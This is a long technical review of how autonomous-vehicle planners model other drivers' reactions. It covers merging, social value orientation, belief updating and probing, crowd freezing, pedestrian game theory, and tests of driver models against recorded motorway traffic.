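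The model's weakness is that its driver nearly always gives way, because the driver always sees the AV coming and has an interest in avoiding a collision. A bold enough merge will therefore appear to work. The model doesn't account for a driver who is looking at a phone or who expects the AV to back off. It also assumes one-way interaction, an assumption that Siebinga and colleagues reject for merging. Dragan, who worked on the planner, calls models of this kind "disappointing" because they assume that each side knows everything relevant about the other.

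Frequent replanning can make up for some of this. Dragan summarises an online experiment in which 234 people shared a route-planning task with a robot. The robot assumed that its partner had the same goal and would follow the jointly optimal plan, but people did not follow that plan. The pair finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the plan after each of the person's moves than when it kept to the original plan. The robot did better still when it inferred the person's next target. However, a wrong route in that task only wasted time, and a merging AV has less opportunity to correct a mistake.

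### How much a driver cares about others

A purely selfish driver gives way only when the alternative is worse for them. Many real drivers make room earlier than that. Social value orientation (SVO), a measure from social psychology, describes how much weight a person gives to others' welfare relative to their own. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) expresses it as an angle φ:

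total reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

At 0° people consider only themselves, at 45° they weigh both sides equally, and at 90° they consider only the other person. Negative angles describe competitive people, who benefit from another's loss.

Suppose the AV is still indicating, and slowing down to let it in would lower the reward of the driver behind by 1 unit and raise the AV's by 3. The driver slows if 3 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which is true when φ is above about 18°, and otherwise keeps going. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) draws the same contrast: an egoistic driver probably holds a constant speed and ignores the merging car, while a prosocial one may slow down or change lanes. A constant-velocity forecast therefore resembles a forecast for a selfish driver, at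 least until the AV is in the way. After that even a selfish driver brakes, so the angle matters most before the AV commits to the merge.

The software has to infer the angle from movement. For each of several candidate angles, it can calculate how probable the driver's observed movement would be, then give more weight to the angles that fit. Dragan uses a common rule for such calculations, in which people usually do what benefits them most but sometimes don't, and the probability of an action is proportional to e^(total reward). In the example, a driver at 0° gets −1 for slowing and 0 for carrying on, and slows with probability

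e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) ≈ 27%.

At 45°, slowing is worth (3 − 1) × 0.71 ≈ 1.4, which gives a probability of about 80% that the driver behind will slow. If the driver slows, the odds of 45° over 0° rise by a factor of about three.

In 2019 Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues combined SVO with a best-response model of merges and left turns across traffic. According to a statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, including SVO reduced prediction errors by 25% on 92 merges by human drivers. Tolstaya and colleagues found a smaller gain from knowing the other car's path, but most of their pairs of vehicles didn't interact, so there was less to gain than in a merge. The 92 merges suggest that drivers differ in a way that SVO captures, but they are too few to show how the gain would vary between roads or countries.

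An angle inferred from a driver's movement can also misrepresent the reason for that movement. A driver who holds their speed may be selfish or may not have seen the indicator. When the AV moves over, the selfish driver will brake, but the inattentive one may not.

Designers can also set the AV's own SVO angle. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* considers values between 0° and 90°, so that the AV yields to a pedestrian when it needs to. It also reports that controllers that combine SVO with a search for Nash equilibria need long and complex computations.

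### Updating a belief about the driver

Instead of settling on one type of driver, a planner can keep a probability for each type. The standard framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of a set of states, some of which the planner can't observe, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each outcome, and the probability of each observation in each state. The hidden part here is whether the driver will yield. The planner's belief is its probability for each possibility, and Bayes' rule updates it:

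new belief ∝ old belief × probability of what the driver just did.

Suppose the AV starts with a 50% belief that the driver will yield. The driver then slows a little. If a yielder does this 80% of the time and a non-yielder 27% of the time, the belief becomes

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 75%.

A second, independent slowdown would raise the belief to 90%. If the driver had held their speed at the start, the belief would have fallen to about 20%.

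The estimated probability depends heavily on whether the evidence is independent. If a planner updates ten times a second and treats every reading of the same slowdown as new evidence, its estimate would go from 50% to above 99.99% within a second.

Whether 75% is enough depends on the rewards. If the driver slows with probability p, the rewards in the table give merging an average value of 4p − 10(1 − p) and waiting an average value of p + 2(1 − p). Merging is better only if p exceeds 80%, so the planner still waits after the first slowdown changes its estimate to 75%.

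An exact solution to the POMDP would also account for what the AV will learn from each action, but computing this quickly becomes infeasible. If the driver could do just two distinguishable things every tenth of a second, a four-second merge would have 2⁴⁰ possible histories, or about a trillion, for each plan. Real speeds and positions vary continuously, so there are even more possibilities. Planners therefore use approximations, and many simply act on the current belief and update it as they go.

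### Probing

An AV that only watches may learn very little, because both kinds of driver hold their speed as long as nothing happens. An AV that drifts towards the lane marking gives them a reason to behave differently. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* turned this into a planning method, often called probing. In the version that Dragan sets out, the AV chooses the plan that maximises

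expected reward + λ × (uncertainty now − expected uncertainty afterwards).

The uncertainty is the entropy of the belief, which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.81 at 75% and 0.47 at 90%. λ sets how much reward the AV will give up for information. In simulation, the planner nudged towards another car's lane and inched forward at a four-way stop, because attentive drivers brake at such moves and distracted drivers carry on. The planner considered only a small set of driving styles to keep the computation manageable.

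In the merge example, probing helps when the AV is unsure whether the other driver is a yielder, but not when it is already nearly certain. Suppose a drift makes 90% of yielders slow down but only 10% of non-yielders, and lowers the AV's reward by 0.3 through lost time and discomfort. Starting from a 50% belief that the driver is a yielder, the AV's best option without probing is to wait, for an average reward of 1.5. If it probes, then merges when the driver slows and waits otherwise, the average rises to 2.25, or 1.95 after subtracting the 0.3. Starting from a 95% belief, merging immediately earns an average of 3.3, while probing first earns about 3.55, or 3.25 after the subtraction, which is slightly worse than merging immediately.

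With a fixed λ, a planner may keep probing beyond that point. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, address this by tying both probing and caution to one quantity, which they call clarity:

clarity = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate of the driver's character).

A variance of 1 gives a clarity of 0.5, and a variance of 0.25 gives 0.8. The planner's cost function includes a penalty proportional to 1 − clarity, so the planner has less reason to probe as it learns. It also keeps an extra safety buffer proportional to the variance. Wang and colleagues prove that probing adds at most the weight on information times (1 − clarity), plus any solver error, to the planned cost. Apart from solver error, this bound falls from half the weight to a fifth as clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The proof assumes that the driver's character stays the same during the encounter. A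 broader result, on how far the planner falls short of one that knows the driver, also assumes that the variance reflects the real size of the errors.

They tested the planner in 5,000 simulated two-vehicle encounters that compared five methods, each in 500 merges and 500 intersection crossings. It succeeded in 94.6% of merges, compared with 86.6% for a reimplementation of the 2018 probing planner. The best competitor, an earlier sampling planner called D-MPPI that also learns about the driver as it acts, succeeded in 92.6% and merged about half a second faster. The planner and D-MPPI had collision rates of 1.2% and 1.4%, or six and seven crashes in 500 runs, which is too small a difference to show which is safer.

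A further 2,880 runs, in which Wang and colleagues removed parts of their planner, are more informative.

| Version of the planner | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Keeps a fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, but doesn't adapt its margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Complete planner | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

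Treating a single estimate as certain was by far the most dangerous choice. The fixed margin had the fewest collisions but was the slowest and completed fewer manoeuvres. In these tests, probing mainly saved time and let the AV complete more manoeuvres, but it was no safer than the fixed margin.

Computing time is also an obstacle. The planner works in steps of 0.1 seconds, but solving each problem took 0.32 seconds for merges and 0.65 seconds for intersections. The reimplemented 2018 planner needed more than a second. D-MPPI was fast enough for merges, at 0.08 seconds, but took 0.26 seconds for intersections.

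*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) describes a planner that keeps beliefs about other road users at two levels. The upper level covers intentions, such as yielding or merging aggressively, and the lower level ways of carrying them out, such as braking gently or suddenly. If another car slows gently, the planner raises the probability that it is yielding and, within yielding, the probability of gentle braking. The planner looks for actions that should reduce the entropy of both levels, and rejects those whose average cost in the worst few per cent of simulated futures is too high.

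In 500 simulated merges, Chakravarty and colleagues' planner succeeded 96% of the time and took about 2 seconds, while three earlier methods succeeded 82% to 92% of the time and took 4.7 to 6.8 seconds. It also left smaller gaps, 7.6 m on average against 8.1 m or more, which they describe as deliberate. The conditions were close to ideal for learning from a reaction because the simulated drivers were deterministic and reacted predictably to probing. The planner still failed in some dense, fast traffic, where it had little room to probe, and it sometimes misread aggressive drivers and crashed.

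Their planner also tries to get other drivers to yield, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a driver slows after the AV drifts across, they may have been willing to yield all along, or the drift may have alarmed them. The difference hardly matters for the present merge, but it would matter if the AV later treated that driver as cooperative, or if its designers wanted to know how much it was imposing on other people.

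### Learned forecasts inside the planner

The planners above reduce a driver to a reward function, an angle or a few intentions. A neural network trained on recorded traffic can represent much more varied reactions if it receives the AV's plan as input. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing parts into a planner that uses such a network.

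One part, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), generates candidate plans. It takes the previous plan, adds random changes to the steering and acceleration many times over, and calculates a cost for each result. The new plan is a weighted average of all the candidates:

weight of a candidate ∝ e^(−(its cost − lowest cost) / β).

With β set to 1, candidates that cost 1, 2 and 5 get weights of about 72%, 27% and 1%. The AV carries out the first action and the process starts again.

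The other part, SMART, is a generative model that predicts traffic by choosing every road user's next small movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model predicts text. Like the forecasting model in *INTERACT*, it works in short steps and receives the AV's planned position at each one. A candidate that drifts across early can therefore cause simulated drivers to start slowing, unlike one that holds back. SMART randomly samples several futures for each candidate because the same drift may lead one driver to yield and another to close the gap.

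This step-by-step method also helps avoid the impossible combinations that a planner can produce when it forecasts each car separately. SMART still generates each car's movement independently within a step, but at the next step each car's movement depends on what all the other cars have just done. If the far car has begun to move into the space, the driver behind can respond to it.

With 1,000 candidate plans and 10 futures for each, this approach would require the network to generate 10,000 futures at every planning step. Mustafa and colleagues group similar plans and run the network on one representative plan from each group, so 20 groups would reduce the number to 200. They assume that people react in much the same way to similar plans. They don't report how long the planner takes to run.

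They compared it with four simpler versions in the nuPlan simulator, where a variant of the IDM controlled the other cars, with some drivers more cooperative than others. All versions used the same forecasting network and MPPI planner, so the differences in their results come from how the two were connected.

| How the planner uses forecasts | Lane changes completed | Ramp collisions | Left-turn collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
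|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AV's plan | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Uses only the AV's previous plan | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Uses each plan, one likely future | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Uses each plan, fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Complete planner | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Every version that used the AV's plan completed more lane changes than the one that ignored it. On the ramp, however, the three partial versions crashed more often than the version that ignored the AV's plan. Mustafa and colleagues explain that planners of this kind tend to treat the AV as a leader to which everyone else adapts, so they overestimate how readily others will yield. The complete planner included several possible reactions, whose probabilities changed as each plan unfolded.

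Each version had only 20 ramp runs and crashed in between zero and five of them. Zero crashes in 20 runs is still compatible with a true crash rate of around 14%. The lane-change percentages fit 16 runs rather than 20, which would mean 12 successes for the complete planner and 6 for the version that ignored the plan. Average speeds were below 4 m/s, far slower than a merge at 20 m/s. However, the simulated drivers followed a different model from the forecasting network, so the planner couldn't succeed merely by sharing their simplifications.

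### Learning by self-play

A planner can also learn to handle other drivers' reactions without forecasting them explicitly. In self-play, copies of one neural network drive all the cars in a simulator. Each copy is rewarded for making progress and penalized for collisions, and training adjusts the network towards behavior that earns more reward. After enough merges, the network learns to merge in ways that have usually worked, given how the other copies react. Apple researchers used self-play in GIGAFLOW, a simulator they presented in 2025, to train a driving policy over 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic without any recordings of human driving.

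Almost all the computation happens during training. On the road, the network maps the current scene to an action without searching through other drivers' possible reactions.

The drawback arises because the merge has two equilibria. Copies of the network could learn that merging cars go first and everyone else slows, or that merging cars always wait. Either convention works among copies, but a network trained on one could do badly among people who follow the other. Giving the copies different rewards, so that some drive impatiently and others cautiously, makes the network less dependent on a single convention, though its training may still not include human habits.

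### What operators disclose

Waymo's system, with its shared decoder, resembles these learned planners most closely. Waymo's researchers have also worked on conditional forecasts, including the one Tolstaya and colleagues tested. But neither the company's account nor Tsui's specifies whether the deployed decoder recomputes other people's motion for each trajectory it considers, whether the system keeps an explicit belief about a particular driver's willingness to yield, or whether it ever moves partly to find out.

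The AV's behaviour would not answer these questions either. Human drivers inch forward at junctions and drift towards a lane before they enter it. An AV whose network was trained to imitate them may seem to be testing another driver when it is only copying a manoeuvre common in its training data, without calculating what it could learn from the response.

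## What theory predicts when reactions are left out or misjudged

A planner that underestimates how readily people make room will wait when it could have gone, while one that overestimates it will move in expecting a gap that doesn't open. Theory can predict the consequences of each mistake and what happens once people learn how an AV behaves. It can also suggest which mistakes are too small to matter.

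### Why a perfect forecast can still leave a robot stuck

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem for robots moving through crowds. The cause seems at first to be uncertainty, which grows at every step when a simple tracker extends each person's motion at constant velocity. If the velocity estimate could be off by 0.5 m/s in any direction, then after four seconds the person could be anywhere in a circle 4 m across, and a few such circles block a corridor. Engineers therefore tried to predict each person's motion more precisely. Some held the uncertainty at a low value, reasoning that the robot would soon replan anyway.

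In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that neither approach can work in general. Even a robot that knows exactly where each person will walk gets stuck once the crowd is dense enough. The robot looks for the path that minimises the sum of its length and a penalty for colliding with anyone. Since the people's paths are fixed, it can only use the space they leave free. As more people enter the same area, that space shrinks and the sum keeps rising, even for the best path. Uncertainty spreads each person's predicted position over more of the floor, which can only raise the sum further, so perfect prediction is the most favourable case.

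The forecast, however, is perfect only for people who ignore the robot. In the notation used earlier, it gives P(others' motion | past) and leaves out the ego plan. If two people walk towards the robot side by side, the planner can send it all the way around them, even in a nearly empty hall, although they would have stepped apart. The proof doesn't establish how dense a crowd has to be before the robot stops, and the robot's cost grows without limit only if ever more people fit into the same area.

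Cars can produce the same result. Suppose an AV in a merging lane is driving beside a stream of cars, all at 20 m/s, with clear gaps of 30 m between them. If its planner requires the 43 m that RSS gave with cautious values, no gap is long enough, and a better forecast does not change this. The AV reaches the end of the lane and stops. Real gaps vary, which helps a little. If they vary at random around an average of 30 m, about one in twenty is long enough to fit the AV with 43 m ahead and behind.

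A planner that expected cooperation would not get in much sooner with the same margins. If the driver behind slowed at 1 m/s², they would need about seven seconds, and would be down to 13 m/s, before the gap satisfied the rule. If the rule instead assumed that every car can brake at 8 m/s², the required distance would fall to 14 m and one second of slowing would be enough. In this example, the choice of margin matters at least as much as whether the planner expects cooperation.

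### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

Trautman's remedy is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd. The model starts with a separate forecast for everyone, including the robot. It then takes each combination of paths and multiplies its probability by a factor for every pair of people at every time step:

1 − α·e^(−d²/(2h²)).

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they touch, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at distance 3h. Combinations in which two people collide become very improbable, while ones in which both bend their paths slightly remain likely. The robot takes the first step of the most probable combination and then recalculates. If someone keeps coming straight, the observations eventually outweigh the prediction that they will move aside, and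 the robot goes around them.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Over about three months they attempted around 800 runs and collected 488. They built the robot up to roughly the shape of a human torso so people would notice it. It had to travel 6 m between a buffet and a pizza counter at up to 0.3 m/s. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, who followed no script, and the planner considered the five people most likely to collide with the robot. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if a collision seemed imminent, and those runs counted as unsafe.

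One version of the cooperative planner assumed a single destination for each person, and the other allowed for several, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain. The noncooperative planner also allowed for several destinations but ignored people's reactions to the robot.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination | 89 | 28% | 42% |
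| Cooperative, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The cooperative planners happened to run in thinner crowds. The last column adjusts for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each level of crowding to the crowds that the noncooperative planner faced. This reduces the best planner's advantage from threefold to about twofold. The adjusted figures are rough because only a few runs took place in the densest crowds, but they still show an advantage for cooperation. The simpler cooperative planner also did better than the noncooperative one, even though it had a cruder model of where each person was going.

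The noncooperative planner tended to creep along the walls to avoid people, which the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do safely. It seldom failed by standing still. A reactive planner, which drove straight ahead and only adjusted its speed, came closer to freezing. In dense crowds it hardly moved until people had left, and none of its 80 runs had an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. People steered the robot by remote control in the other 85 runs and never needed an emergency stop. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder, even the better cooperative planner failed in all five of its runs.

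Trautman both designed the cooperative planners and decided when to stop the robot, so the safety judgements were not independent. The diners may have made room partly for the operator. The results are also hard to apply to roads. A robot moving at 0.3 m/s can stop almost at once, whereas a car at 20 m/s needs 25 m even when it brakes at 8 m/s². Diners can step aside in any direction and have no formal right of way, while a driver can often only change speed and may have legal priority. The study is good evidence that a planner can fail because it leaves out cooperation, but it can't show how often this happens at a motorway merge.

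It also doesn't show that a planner needs an explicit model of cooperation. The reactive planner rejected any speed with more than a 30% chance of collision. With a higher limit it would have moved more, and people might have stepped aside whether or not the software predicted it. Likewise, an AV that accepts a margin of 12 m on either side can enter a 30 m gap without another driver making room. But the smaller margin applies to every driver, including one who is about to speed up. With a model of cooperation, the planner could accept a short gap only when the driver behind seems willing to lengthen it.

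Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, accept Trautman's argument about perfect predictions, but their robot doesn't explicitly predict what anyone will do. A network trained by reinforcement learning turns laser scans, the robot's speed and its next goal directly into a movement command. They report that the complete system, which also helps the robot recover its position when it gets lost, outperformed earlier methods in simulated and real environments. Trautman's conclusion that a cooperation model is "critical" therefore seems too strong. The robot has to act in a way that lets people cooperate, but it may be able to learn this without a separate model of them.

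### Gaps that exist only if someone yields

Trautman rejects the simpler way to include reactions of assuming that everyone will give way to whatever the robot does. A robot that assumed this would never freeze, but it would be aggressive and possibly dangerous, because it would plan as though it controlled the crowd.

The merge shows how expensive this assumption can be. Suppose waiting costs the AV 1, merging costs nothing if the driver behind yields, and merging costs C if the driver doesn't. If the driver yields with probability p, then

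expected cost of merging = (1 − p) × C,

and merging is better than waiting only if p is greater than 1 − 1/C. The table gives the expected cost for three invented values of C.

| Chance that the driver yields | AV can still turn back (C = 2) | Someone must brake hard (C = 10) | Collision (C = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1 | 100 |
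| 70% | 0.6 | 3 | 300 |

A planner that assumes other drivers will always yield puts zero in every cell and merges every time. If 70% of drivers yield, as in the earlier example, and the rest force someone to brake hard, the average penalty for those merges is 3, three times the penalty for waiting. If a refusal to yield meant a collision, even a 99% chance of yielding would be far too low to justify merging.

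The opposite error, wrongly expecting the driver to refuse, is less harmful each time because the AV loses at most 1 by waiting. But the AV may repeat the mistake at each new gap, and after ten gaps it has lost as much as in one merge that forced someone to brake hard. The total loss therefore stays small only if the AV soon gets a gap that it will accept.

Searching through many plans can make overconfidence worse. If a model is too optimistic about some plans and too pessimistic about others, the plan that looks best is more likely to be one it is too optimistic about. This may partly explain why, in the simulations by Mustafa and colleagues, planners that partially accounted for reactions crashed more often on the ramp than the one whose predictions ignored the AV's plan.

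The consequences of a refusal also depend on when the AV notices it. A driver who accelerates at 1 m/s² has closed the gap by 0.5 m after one second and by 2 m after two. If the AV detects this before it crosses the lane marking, it can turn back, and in the example a 50% chance of yielding is then enough to justify trying. But half a metre is easy to mistake for sensor noise, and by the time the evidence is clear, the AV may already be partly in the lane and unable to turn back.

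Willingness to yield can also change during an encounter. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (Sun, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) criticises planners that reduce a person's response to one predicted path, because a single path doesn't show how much further the person would move. Someone who has already stepped well aside may be unwilling to give more room, and a driver who has let one car in may refuse to let in a second.

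Their method keeps a probability for each path a person might take and updates it in rounds:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−expected collision penalty).

Suppose the driver behind is initially equally likely to hold speed or slow down. If holding speed carries an expected penalty of 1, given what the AV is likely to do, and slowing carries none, the probability of slowing rises to about 73%. The method then updates the AV's probabilities in the same way, then the driver's again, so that each adapts to the other. The spread of probabilities over paths represents how flexible each person is. But Sun and colleagues estimate the initial spread from observed movement, so a wide spread may only mean that the software has little information about that person. A planner that treats that lack of information as flexibility would again be overconfident.

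### Crossing in front of a car that always stops

Overconfidence is less of a concern for an AV that nearly always gives way, but other people can take advantage of it. Suppose waiting at the kerb costs a pedestrian 1 and being hit costs 1,000. Stepping out is worthwhile if

chance that the car fails to stop × 1,000 < 1,

or in other words if that chance is below 0.1%. If one human driver in 200 fails to stop, stepping out costs 5 on average and the pedestrian waits. If an AV fails to stop once in 100,000 times, stepping out costs 0.01 and the pedestrian goes.

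Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses encounters between pedestrians and vehicles as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball's summary for planners, explains that pedestrians usually yield today, even with the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An AV that is never drunk or distracted and always obeys the law removes this deterrent, provided it has room to brake. At 50 km/h, an AV that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 19 m to stop.

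Drivers can exploit the AV in the same way. In the merging game from the previous section, the driver behind gets a payoff of 4 by closing the gap when the AV waits and 1 by slowing. Once drivers know that AVs wait, they have less reason to make room, so a cautious planner could make its own freezing problem worse. Millard-Ball adds that AVs might cut in front of each other, since each could rely on the other to brake.

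If always yielding invites exploitation, the AV might need to press on occasionally. In one equilibrium of a single round of chicken, with the payoffs above for both sides, each side presses on 0.1% of the time. At that rate, neither side gains by switching between pressing on and waiting. Both press on and collide once in a million encounters.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) extends the game over several turns. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes the model as two road users approaching a crossing point on a grid. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square or two. Each wants to arrive early but not to crash, and both know they have the same preferences. The model solves the game backwards, from the squares nearest the crossing point to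 those farthest away. The best strategies are random, because a player whose moves were predictable could be exploited, so there is always some chance that both make matching choices all the way to the crossing point and collide. If they chose by tossing coins, one pair in 64 would make matching choices on six turns in a row.

Neither player in the model can stop completely, turn aside or signal except through position, so the model doesn't show that a real AV must sometimes hit people to make progress. Fox and colleagues suggest adding other signals to reduce the chance of a collision. A deterrent can also be much milder than a crash. It works whenever its probability times the pedestrian's loss from it exceeds the loss from waiting, so a horn blast that carries a loss of 2 and comes 60% of the time is enough. Camara and colleagues propose penalties of this kind, including the horn and,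 less practically, a jet of water.

Camara and colleagues also had 16 people play the game in pairs on a board, first without prizes and then for chocolates. The preferences that best explained the players' moves gave more weight to saving time than to avoiding a crash, and players collided more often when playing for chocolates. They attribute this to the competitive setting and present the study mainly as a demonstration of the method.

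On real roads, they note, a crash is usually millions of times worse than losing a second of travel time. This weakens the case for exploitation as well. If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, rather than a thousand, stepping out is worthwhile only when the car fails less than once in a million times. No pedestrian could verify such a low failure rate, so behaviour will probably depend on how safe AVs seem. Camara and colleagues suggest that this impression can form quickly, citing reports of people stepping in front of automated minibuses for fun.

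The law also affects whether a pedestrian steps out. Where crossing away from a junction is illegal, a fine of 50 imposed one time in 20 adds an expected loss of 2.5 to crossing, more than the pedestrian would lose by waiting. Millard-Ball lists stricter enforcement and roadside fences among the possible responses, but also giving more streets over to pedestrians. Where pedestrians already have priority, it seems wrong to call their behavior exploitation, because they would only be using a right that they now give up for fear of human drivers.

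Pedestrians may also be unable to tell which cars are automated. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball acknowledges in the paper that they may therefore keep waiting while automated and human-driven cars share the road. If human drivers fail to stop 0.5% of the time and AVs almost always stop, the average failure rate falls below 0.1% only once more than 80% of cars are automated. Pedestrians lose this reason to wait if AVs are easy to recognise, for example by their roof sensors.

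Habit and courtesy probably matter as well. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly among the scooters while tourists hesitate and then dash, because only the residents know what local drivers will do. Pedestrians may keep their habits for years after AVs arrive, whether they are used to waiting for cars or to stepping out. Others may wait out of consideration for the passengers. If stepping out gains a pedestrian 1 unit and makes the people in the car lose 3 units, anyone with a social value orientation above about 18° would let the car pass. But a few inconsiderate pedestrians could still hold up a busy street, so courtesy would have to be very common to keep traffic moving.

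### How accurate a model has to be

Markkula and Dogar think a planner's model of people needs to be accurate only where the outcome is sensitive to it, so the planner may not need to model everything from a driver's attention to local manners. They judge the outcome by safety, performance and human satisfaction, and they describe a person's possible behaviour using two envelopes. The feasible envelope contains everything the person can do, without superhuman reactions, that still achieves their task acceptably. The preferred envelope, inside it, contains what they would choose to do. A robot that forces someone out of the preferred envelope makes the encounter slower or less pleasant. If it forces them out of the feasible envelope, the encounter may fail, which in traffic can mean a crash.

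In the merge, the driver behind might prefer to brake at no more than 2 m/s² but be able to brake at 8 m/s² after a second's delay. The IDM calculation gave 3.75 m/s² for an instant lane change, which this driver would dislike but could manage. The 11 m/s² that resulted from ignoring the indicator for two seconds is outside the feasible envelope. An AV that plans to demand no more than 1 m/s² doesn't need to know exactly how this driver brakes, because a moderate error still leaves the driver inside the preferred envelope.

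What a robot needs to model about a person depends on the task, as two examples from household robots show. When a person and a robot made tea together, success depended on how quickly the person understood the robot's movements, so modeling that understanding helped. Modeling the person's arm movements would have made no difference, because the person could handle the objects as they liked. When a robot handed over dishes, however, modeling the person's arm movements made the handover smooth.

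The same reasoning supports their view, described earlier, that car-following tolerates simpler models than merging. Suppose an AV is driving at 20 m/s with another car 36 m behind, and the forecast of that car's acceleration is wrong by 1 m/s² for four seconds. The gap could end up anywhere between 28 and 44 m. Even at 28 m the other car is more than a second behind, so the AV does not need to change its plan. In the merge, the same error leaves a gap between 7 and 23 m, and a planner that requires a one-second gap would accept 23 m but reject 7 m.

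Markkula and Dogar think that modelled drivers in merging probably need to signal, pursue consistent goals, and accommodate others as much as local rules and norms lead people to expect. Engineers can test these features by removing one at a time, in simulation or with human participants, and seeing whether encounters turn out differently. Wang and colleagues and Mustafa and colleagues made similar comparisons for planners, but only against simulated drivers.

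Sensitivity also depends on the planner. An AV that insists on 43 m rarely merges in front of anyone, so it is hardly affected by how the driver behind reacts, whereas an AV that accepts 12 m depends heavily on that reaction. A driver model could therefore be accurate enough for a cautious planner but dangerous in an assertive one, and engineers who reduce the margins to prevent freezing would have to test the model again. They may also have to retest it as people get used to AVs, since a driver who has learned that AVs back off may no longer prefer to make room.

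Markkula and Dogar also argue that a network trained on recorded traffic may be excellent without helping researchers see which parts of human behaviour decide the outcome. It could predict positions to within half a metre on average and still be wrong about the few drivers who close the gap. Until researchers know which reactions a safe merge depends on, they can't conclude from a low average error that the network is good enough for merging.

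## Tests of driver models against recorded human driving

Researchers can easily test a driver model on recordings of real traffic by putting it in the position of a recorded driver and comparing what it does with what the driver did. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) found that designers of interaction-aware planners had mostly skipped this step. The designers had tested their planners among simulated drivers, or among people steering cars in a top-down view much like a video game. As far as Siebinga and colleagues knew, nobody had checked either the IDM or the reward-maximising driver against natural driving for use in such planners.

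### Rebuilding a planner's driver model

They rebuilt the driver model from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the best-response planner described earlier, because its creators had published enough mathematics and code to copy. The modelled driver picks the actions that maximise

R = θ₁ × speed + θ₂ × lane + θ₃ × road edge + θ₄ × collision.

The model uses the same four features for every driver. They measure how far the driver is from their desired speed, and how close the car is to the lane centre, the edge of the road and other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning fits the weights of these features, θ₁ to θ₄, to one driver's recorded path.

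The recordings came from highD, a collection of drone footage from six places on German motorways. The drivers did not know they were being filmed, so they had no reason to drive unusually well. Siebinga and colleagues extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward function has no term for that rule.

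Siebinga and colleagues fitted separate weights to each lane change. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them, or 41%. In 97% of the failures, the procedure seemed to be moving toward a weight that rewarded drivers for departing from their desired speed, which had been set to the highest speed recorded for that vehicle. They suggest that forcing this weight to act as a penalty might have prevented the failures.

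The next test was the easiest possible one. Each of the 3,279 fitted driver models started at the beginning of the lane change it had been fitted to and was given the exact future paths of the surrounding cars.

| What the fitted driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

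The model reproduced fewer than one in four of the original lane changes if failed fits are included. The other cars followed their recorded paths, so a car coming up from behind could not brake for the fitted driver. This may explain some of the collisions, but not why some drivers left the road.

### Which manoeuvre, and how

The table covers only what Siebinga and colleagues call tactical behaviour, the manoeuvre a driver carries out. Operational behaviour is how the driver carries it out, for example how close they get to the car ahead. Siebinga and colleagues check the manoeuvre first because normal gaps differ between lane changes and car-following, and because there is little point in assessing the margins of a lane change that ends in a crash.

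For the operational check they used two measures:

time gap = distance to the car ahead / own speed

time to collision = distance to the car ahead / closing speed.

When human drivers crossed the lane marking, their time gap averaged 1.05 s, and their average closing rate would have led to a collision in about 5 s. For the fitted driver models that changed lane, the corresponding figures were 0.85 s and about 2 s. Both differences are statistically clear but small compared with the variation among drivers. The fitted models that stayed in lane tended to tailgate, while people following another car let the gap grow and shrink around a preferred value.

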